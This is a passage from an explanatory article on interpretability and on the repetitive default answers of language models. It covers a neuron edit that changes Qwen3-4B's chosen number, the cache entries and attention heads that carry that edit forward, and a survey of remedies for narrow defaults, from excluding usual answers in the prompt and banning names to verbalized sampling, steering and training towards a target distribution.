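As the researchers had predicted, the edit raised the odds of 17 against 23, by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.40 nat. Both numbers became less probable, but 23 lost a larger fraction of its probability. The odds of 17 against 15, however, fell from about 1.48 to 0.97. Since 23 had almost no chance of being chosen before or after the edit, the change in its odds against 17 didn't affect the answer. An investigator who had tracked only 17 and 23 would have concluded that the edit strengthened the model's preference for 17.

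The probabilities changed smoothly as the researchers increased the dose, but the reply switched once, between 87.5% and 100% of the full dose. Editing the control neuron did not change the reply at any dose they tried.

The edit lowered the odds of 17 against 15 on all eighteen prompts, by an average of 0.28 nat, and its effect on this prompt wasn't exceptional. This prompt differed from the others because the two numbers were already close. The gap between them, whichever was ahead, was 0.39 nat here, at least 3 nats on every other prompt, and 19.8 nats on the median prompt. Huang and Liu also chose this prompt after seeing that the answer had switched. The case shows that the edit can change an answer, but not how often it would.

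A prediction can estimate the probabilities well and still get the answer wrong. The researchers predicted the new distribution for this prompt from the median response to the edit on the other seventeen prompts. The error was 89% smaller than if they had assumed no change, but the prediction wrongly put 17 ahead of 15 by 0.11 nat.

### How the edit outlasts the first digit

Qwen3-4B writes these numbers one digit at a time, so both replies begin with "1". Huang and Liu applied the edit only at the position just before the number and removed it before the network processed the "1". The text was then the same in both runs and nothing was altering the neuron, yet the next digit differed. They measured this with the log-odds of 7 against 5 after the first digit:

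$$m = \log P(7 \mid \text{text so far}, 1) - \log P(5 \mid \text{text so far}, 1)$$

Without the edit, $m$ was +0.390, and with it $m$ was −0.030.

The influence must come from the cache of keys and values. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an edit at the last position of a prompt persists only if it changes a key or value that the model reads later. In layer 29, the MLP comes after the attention heads, so editing its neuron can change the cache only in layers 30 to 35 and only at the edited position. The researchers confirmed this in the saved values. When they swapped all the affected entries between the two runs, each run continued exactly as the other had.

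Swapping two layers at a time showed that the entries for layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect, about 68% of the total change in $m$ in either direction.

| Swap in layers 32–33 | $m$ before the swap | $m$ after the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entries into the unedited run | +0.390 | +0.104 | 17 |
| Unedited entries into the edited run | −0.030 | +0.257 | 17 |

The two swaps moved $m$ by almost the same amount, but only the second changed the answer. The edited run was 0.03 nat from a tie, so a small change in $m$ was enough to restore 17, while the unedited run was 0.39 nat away. Each of the three pairs of layers restored 17 in the edited run, and none produced 15 in the unedited run. Counting changed answers would therefore have made the three pairs look equally important.

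Within layers 32 and 33, swapping only the values, which carry the content that attention passes on, produced about 54% of the edit's full effect. Swapping only the keys, which help determine where attention goes, produced about 14%.

Other experiments have used the cache to change what a model writes. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, got small models to write out more of their reasoning by making a single change to the cache after the prompt. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned models to adopt habits, such as always replying in German, then copied the cache from a fine-tuned model into the original one. The German replies and most of the other habits carried over, at least in part, while skills such as extracting data records mostly didn't. Much of the effect came from a few positions, including the last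 token of the prompt. If post-training stores a default in the same way, the last token would be a good place to look for it, though Loos and Eberle didn't test choices among valid examples.

### The heads that read the altered cache

Huang and Liu next looked for the attention heads that passed on the edit's influence. They repeated the edited run with the unedited values restored in layers 32 and 33, and recorded each head's output while the network processed the "1". They then copied selected outputs into the ordinary edited run. If a head had passed on the edit's influence, copying in its recorded output should move $m$ back towards 7.

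Copying the output of head 26 in layer 33 raised $m$ from −0.030 to +0.123 and restored 17. This increase of 0.153 nat was about 82% of the effect of copying all 32 heads in the layer, but only 36% of the edit's original effect on $m$. Copying the other 31 heads together raised $m$ by just 0.034 nat but also restored 17, so the changed answer alone would have been poor evidence that head 26 was special.

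The control for this step was weak. Head 0 had almost no effect on $m$, but its output had also changed only 4.4% as much as head 26's. The step had no comparison head whose output changed about as much as head 26's.

Head 26 had a much larger final effect than the other heads, even though their direct contributions were almost the same. To find out why, the researchers repeated the test with the outputs of the MLPs in layers 34 and 35 fixed at the values they had in the edited run before any heads were replaced. This kept the MLPs' usual contribution but stopped them from responding to the new head outputs.

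| Outputs copied into the edited run | Direct contribution to $m$ | Final effect on $m$ | Final effect with the late MLPs held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 26 | 0.022 | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| The other 31 heads | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Difference | −0.001 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |

Fixing the late MLPs reduced the difference between the final effects from 0.119 to 0.0025 nat, so nearly all of head 26's advantage came from how these MLPs responded to its output. The two interventions would have looked about equal under direct logit attribution, which covers only the first column of numbers. The model still produced 17 under all four interventions, but with the MLPs fixed, 7 led 5 by less than 0.004 nat.

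Holding the late MLPs fixed also reduced the difference in effect between head 26 and the other heads on two other prompts. On one, the difference fell from 0.147 to 0.010 nat. On the other, it fell from 0.045 to −0.010 nat, so the other heads had slightly more effect than head 26.

### Influence without a change of answer

The switch from 17 to 15 hasn't recurred with another wording. When Huang and Liu tried "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." with a 5% larger dose, the edit lowered $m$ by 0.36 nat, nearly as much as on the first prompt. But $m$ started at 10.93, so the odds of 7 against 5 fell only from roughly 56,000:1 to 39,000:1, and the model answered 17 in every test.

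The researchers then wrote twelve more wordings, after setting rules for which ones they would use. One rule was that the model had to answer 17 without any edit. Only one wording qualified. The model answered 15 on five of the others and 5, 23 or 25 on three, and on the remaining three it reached the 80-token limit without completing a choice. With the qualifying wording, the edit lowered $m$ from 5.85 to 5.44, and the answer stayed at 17 in all ten runs.

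One of the twelve prompts met the rules, and the researchers didn't intervene on the other eleven. Those eleven therefore provide no evidence about whether the edit works, and one in twelve isn't its success rate. The replies also show how much the default depends on wording. With one greedy reply per prompt, 15 was the most common answer, but the answers varied even though all twelve prompts asked for the same thing.

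A stronger edit might change the answer more often. But if the effect grew in proportion to the edit's size, closing the median gap of 19.8 nats would take an edit about seventy times as large. Che and Li's results show that an edit far outside a component's usual range can change behaviour without revealing much about how the model normally works.

Some single neurons control an answer more reliably. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In most examples, scaling one neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Each of those questions has one right answer, and that neuron helps the model give it, whereas L29:8172 shifts probability among answers that are all valid.

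### The natural preference for 17

These edits impose a change on the neuron. A separate question is whether the neuron's ordinary variation explains why the model's choices differ from one prompt to the next. To test this, Huang and Liu paired ordinary requests for a number with requests for a random one. They replaced the neuron's activation on one prompt with its value from the other, and measured how far the answer distribution moved towards that of the other prompt:

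$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{JS}(p_j^{\text{edited}},\, p_j^{\text{other}})}{\sum_j \text{JS}(p_j^{\text{original}},\, p_j^{\text{other}})}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the sums are over the pairs of prompts. $F$ is 1 if every distribution comes to match the other prompt's, 0 if the distributions get no closer overall, and negative if they get farther away overall.

| Replaced part | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
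|---|---|---|
| The selected neuron | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| The whole residual stream at layer 29 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Much of the difference between the two kinds of request was in the residual stream at layer 29, but the selected neuron carried almost none of it. A second test used requests that asked for every number to be equally likely, and average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.017 across the three models. However, in 7% to 13% of the swaps in this test, the distribution moved by more than 0.1 in total variation distance, sometimes towards the other prompt's distribution and sometimes away from it.

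Huang and Liu don't claim to have found the origin of the preference for 17, and they haven't identified what sets the activation of L29:8172 or which training data produced the preference. This neuron is also unlikely to be the source of the default at 1–30, because they kept only neurons whose removal left 17 as the most common answer there. Its effect also reverses with the range. On all twelve original wordings, removing it lowered the odds of 17 against 15 when the range was 1–30 and raised them when the range was 1–40.

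## Changing a default and checking what replaces it

When Huang and Liu edited a neuron, a model's number changed from 17 to 15, which had already been its second-ranked answer. Many remedies likewise replace one default with another. An investigator therefore has to check whether the old answer has gone, which answer now comes first, and whether the new answers are varied, valid and as good as before.

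The cheapest remedies change only the prompt. Others change how the software samples, how the network runs, or how developers train it.

### Asking for an unusual answer

Parikh asked the 44 models from the earlier census to name "an unusual fruit". They named 12 different fruits, up from 4 when asked for any fruit. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three fruits made up 84%. Most models had replaced their default fruit with a default unusual fruit. Durian is a valid answer, and it may be ideal for one person who wants to hear about something new. The prompt fails only if the aim is to give different people different fruits.

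Varying the wording at random can have a larger effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this with five open survey questions, such as which US city the respondent lives in. Four open models answered each question 200 times, either with one fixed wording or with one of ten paraphrases drawn at random for each call. Paraphrasing raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, while changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01. For Qwen3-8B's choice of city, entropy rose from 0.38 to 2.37 nats, which is roughly like going from an even choice among 1.5 cities to an even choice among 11.

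Paraphrasing increased variety most where the answers had been most repetitive, and reduced it in the two cases where they were already most varied. A model may still favour a particular answer for each wording, and entropy doesn't measure whether the extra answers are good.

### Excluding the usual answer

Blocking a model's default answer tends to make the next most likely answer the new default. In the first section's example of three trees, blocking oak without changing the other scores would raise maple from 11.4% to 73% and larch from 4.2% to 27%.

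Excluding an answer in the prompt can also change the scores, but the results look similar. In the same study, GPT-4o was told which answer not to give and was called 200 times for each request.

| Request | Usual answer | Top answer after excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Random integer from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | 37 (52%) |
| Random integer from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | 3 (71%) |
| Random letter | G (47%) | K (16%) |

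The model never gave the excluded answer. It gave 22 of the 25 remaining letters at least once, but only 20 of the 99 remaining integers up to 100.

A longer list of exclusions can cause the same problem, as Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) showed with overused names such as Elara and Elias in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. They collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given items in order. They compared eight ways of naming the characters. One was to list the model's own 20 most frequent names in the prompt and forbid them.

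Their measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ named characters, this probability is

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six names occur once each. The measure is then 12/90, or about 13%. If a ban on Elara changed all four to Hemlock, the measure would not change. To detect such a swap, the researchers split the sum into known names and new names. A name counted as known if it made up at least 2% of a model's names without any remedy.

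| Method | From known names | From new names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer that requests rewrites | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer is an extra step that checks each story's names against a running count and triggers a rewrite if a name has appeared too often. The averages cover 19 models and leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters.

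In the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, the ban lowered the total concentration by more than three quarters. The part from known names fell by 6.8 percentage points, while the part from new names rose by only 1.1. These figures support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that bans merely displace the concentration.

The replacement names are a stronger objection. Under the ban, Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and the most common name in Qwen 3.6 35B changed from Elara to Zog. The share of characters whose first name appears in an official register of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Invented names can suit a fantasy story, but a ban that pushes most characters towards them changes more than how often names repeat.

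The ban made the problem worse for Llama 3.3 70B, which began naming its characters much more often and repeatedly used Zorvath (78 times) and Zephyrine (73 times). A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect across the models, and repetition rose in 13 of the 20. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins should be checked the same way, by counting what the metaphors mention instead.

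### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy alongside their account of typicality bias. The user prompts the model for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model wrote oak 0.4, maple 0.3, larch 0.2 and ginkgo 0.1, the program would pick larch a fifth of the time, even if the model almost never names it when asked for one tree. Writing a list makes the model name answers other than its first choice, much as Yan and Jia's models suppressed Beijing after writing it.

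The study of GPT-4o compared the two kinds of request on five tasks where the prompt stated the probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other. The average total variation distance from the stated distribution was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call, and 0.03 when it wrote out probabilities and a program made the draws. With seven other ways of asking for a single answer, including step-by-step reasoning, the average was at least 0.43.

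In those tasks, the model could copy the numbers from the prompt. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and didn't give the model a distribution. With verbalized sampling, the average distance from the real answers was 0.23, compared with 0.46 when the model answered once as each of 100 different people.

The random draw has to happen outside the model. When GPT-4o was asked for a list of 20 draws, the list as a whole matched the target closely, but ten separate lists had almost the same order, so someone who always took the first item would get nearly the same answer every time. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails.

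Verbalized sampling also fails if the stated probabilities are wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried it on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 distributions, such as the highest roll of several dice. The median distance from the target distribution, beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance, fell only from 0.589 to 0.518. The model could usually name the type of distribution, but the probabilities it wrote were no better than its single answers.

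For character names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the model write each story with placeholders, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Drawing one set at random lowered the chance of a shared name by 89%, from 7.3% to 0.8%. Placeholders alone lowered it much less, and Elara was still the most common name in 8 of the 19 models. Even with the random draw, Elara remained the most common name throughout Qwen 3.5 9B's 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. Each request was separate, so the model had no record of having used the name before.

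The researchers therefore added a memory. A program counts how often each name has occurred and adds up these frequencies for each proposed set. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's stated probability for set $i$ and $s_i$ is this sum, the program chooses the set with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\hat{p}_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat{p}_j\,e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 10, a set whose names account for 10% of earlier characters keeps 37% of its weight. A stricter version rejects any set containing a name that accounts for 2% or more, unless every set contains one. It lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept 44% of English names real.

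Part of this success comes from surnames. The measure counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, and about 40% of the names chosen with this method had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% without a remedy. On first names alone, the strict version scored 1.0% and the reviewer 1.1%, so this method's advantage almost disappears. The method also used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

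A method that rejects repeated names is bound to do well on a measure of repetition, so readers' opinions matter more. Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each story. They preferred the strict version's names in 6 of the 8 comparisons with a clear result, but judged the stories written without a remedy more creative in 7 of 10. Either result could easily be due to chance.

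### Raising the temperature

Many defaults are too strong for a higher temperature to spread out the answers. If one answer leads another by $g$ logits, odds of 7 to 3 require a temperature of

$$\tau = \frac{g}{\ln(7/3)}$$

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose one option 70% of the time and the other 30%, the first option led by 14.75 logits. Getting a 70/30 split from that lead would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. Without the instruction, the lead was only 6.5 logits, so stating the desired proportions made the answer less varied.

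A temperature of 17 would be unusable anyway, because it would apply to every token in the vocabulary. A nonsense token with a logit 20 below the top answer's would be almost a third as probable as that answer, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

Temperature also can't change which single token is most probable. Arabi and colleagues used the best temperature for each of their 100 distributions, which requires knowing the target in advance, and removed only 19% of the error. Temperature is more useful when the top token's lead is small, like oak's lead over maple in the first section, provided that the service applies the setting.

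### Changing the network

Researchers have also tried to increase variety by steering. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026; not the Zhu who studied coding agents) generate several replies in parallel and push their activations apart at every token. The method adds a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the activation vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ of each reply $i$. The added vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, and the method looks for ones that maximize the volume spanned by the sums $\mathbf{h}_i+\mathbf{v}_i$. With two replies, this volume is the area of a parallelogram, which is close to zero when the two sums point in nearly the same direction.

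The method produced more varied software tests and scientific ideas than ordinary sampling, without losing quality. But it coordinates only the replies in one batch, so two people who ask for a tree in separate conversations could still both get an oak.

Editing the weights affects every conversation. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, compare a model's activity on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", with its activity on plain ones, such as "Be precise". Each weight $W_{ij}$, which multiplies input $x_j$, gets an importance score for each set of prompts:

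$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\sum_t |x_j(t)|$$

where the sum covers all tokens in the prompts. The method selects the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones, and multiplies them by a constant slightly or moderately above 1. It needs no example answers and no further training.

Schapiro and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared the edit with ordinary activation steering. The tasks were to list ten words as different in meaning as possible, give unusual uses for an object, and come up with a game-show challenge.

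| Measure | No change | Activation steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a model's words taken by its ten most common | 25.5% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Fall in similarity between replies, object uses | n/a | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Fall in similarity between replies, game-show challenges | n/a | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The researchers recomputed the ten most common words after each change, so a new set of equally strong favourites would have kept the share at 25.5%. The drop of 10.2 percentage points therefore reflects a wider spread of words. But they chose the weight edit's settings by its score on this same task, which probably inflates the result. On object uses, activation steering reduced repetition more than the weight edit did.

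The weight edit also had drawbacks. In one study, 720 raters found the edited models' suggested uses for objects more original and surprising, but less useful. One edited model proposed hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.1 percentage points on average. When the researchers left weights that seemed important for MMLU out of the edit, accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They take this as evidence that variety and factual knowledge depend on the same weights, although a different way of scoring importance might find separate weights for each.

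### Training towards a chosen distribution

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2024 work on diffuse distributions trained the probabilities directly. If $q(x)$ is the probability that answer $x$ should have and $\pi(x)$ is the model's own, the training minimises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_x q(x)\log\pi(x)$$

With ten valid trees and a $q$ of 0.1 for each, the loss is lowest when the model gives every tree a probability of 0.1.

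Arabi and colleagues used this method as a baseline for their own, which relies on reinforcement learning. Their method draws a group of replies to the same prompt and rewards those whose answers are too rare in the group. The reward for reply $i$, with answer $x_i$, is

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i)-\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other replies that gave the same answer. Suppose each of ten trees should have a probability of 0.1, and half of the other replies say oak while none says larch. A reply of "oak" then earns −0.8 and a reply of "larch" earns +0.2.

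Each reply needs its own reward because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from it. If every reply got the same score for how well the group matched the target, the subtraction would leave zero for all of them and the model would learn nothing.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on five types of distribution that it never saw in training.

| Training | Median excess distance from target | MMLU | Following instructions (IFEval) |
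|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for rare answers | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training matched the distributions used in training more closely, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Training with the reward left those abilities almost unchanged. In a separate run on opinion surveys and draws from urns, training with the reward cut the error on new prompts of the same kinds by 80% to 92%, while the model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

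All these results depend on a target for how often each answer should appear, and the prompts usually included one. "Name a tree" doesn't, so a developer would first have to decide how often a model should say oak. If every known species had an equal chance, almost every answer would be a tree that most readers have never heard of.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) avoid setting a target by preserving the variety learned in pretraining (*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*). They insert short tags into the pretraining text that describe each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, so the model learns to write tags before text. The SFT examples also contain tags, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns how to respond to a given set of tags without learning to prefer the ones in the SFT data. Given a request for a story, it first writes tags, perhaps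 with Baghdad as the location, and then a story that matches them.

To measure variety, the researchers had another model label eight attributes of each story, including the main character's name and the setting, and then averaged the entropy of the labels.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
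| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Springer and colleagues emphasise the 85% result, the best of the three. The average score on nine reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every size. An evaluation using a model as judge also found more variety at a given level of quality, though some of the new stories are odd. One "Once upon a time" story opened with a rise in crime and a decline in medicine.

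Developers can't easily add this method to an existing model. Most of the benefit disappeared when the base model's pretraining text had no tags, and also when a fully trained model wrote its story without writing tags first. The tests used small models, so they don't show whether the method would work in a model as large as a commercial assistant.

### Whether the model can still give another answer

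Training a model to adopt a new default can make it less able to give the alternatives, even on request. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday value questions, and also told them explicitly which side to answer from. At first the models could follow either instruction on most questions. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. By the end, Llama 3.1 could follow both instructions on almost none of the new questions.

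The researchers tested whether the models could not tell which answer matched the instruction, or could tell but did not give it. They described one side and asked the models which of two answers expressed it. Performance on this task fell at nearly the same rate as the ability to follow the instruction, and the models failed mostly the same questions on both tests. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but this ability also declined with more training.

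A small amount of SFT on the matching task alone reversed the loss, raising both abilities from near zero to over 90%, and the trained default largely remained. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so part of the recovery may simply have carried over from one to the other.

This training was deliberately one-sided, and each question offered only two options, so it exaggerates what a developer would do to make answers more varied. But it shows that measuring only the default isn't enough after changing it. For example, a model trained to name many different trees should still answer "oak" when asked which tree grows from an acorn.

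Dierking and colleagues also tested adding a penalty to the reward to keep the mix of views close to proportions the developer chooses. In theory, the penalty changes only how often each view appears, not how the model expresses it. In two early experiments, the mix moved closer to the chosen proportions, and the model still learned what the reward favoured on a different value.

### When to keep the default

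A default doesn't always need fixing. Dierking and colleagues argue that a narrow default can be a useful fallback when a model lacks context, as long as the user can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches once it learns the user is vegan. The coding agents had this kind of default, since they returned an ID in the simplest form but followed the existing code when it did otherwise.

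A conventional example also has a practical advantage, because the reader probably knows it already. Someone explaining how a seed becomes a tree can just say "oak", but may have to explain what a hornbeam is. Less conventional choices can also have drawbacks. In the results for variety, raters found the more original object uses less useful, and banning familiar names caused many real names to be replaced with invented ones.

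These drawbacks matter less when a user asks for ideas, or when someone will see many outputs together. Calling a heroine Elara does little harm in one story, but the repetition is a problem for a publisher with a thousand stories that all use the name.

None of these studies measured whether readers understand an explanation better with a conventional example. An experiment could give two groups the same explanation, using an oak as the example for one group and a hornbeam for the other, and test what each group remembers. If the groups did equally well, there would be less reason to keep oak as the default in explanations.
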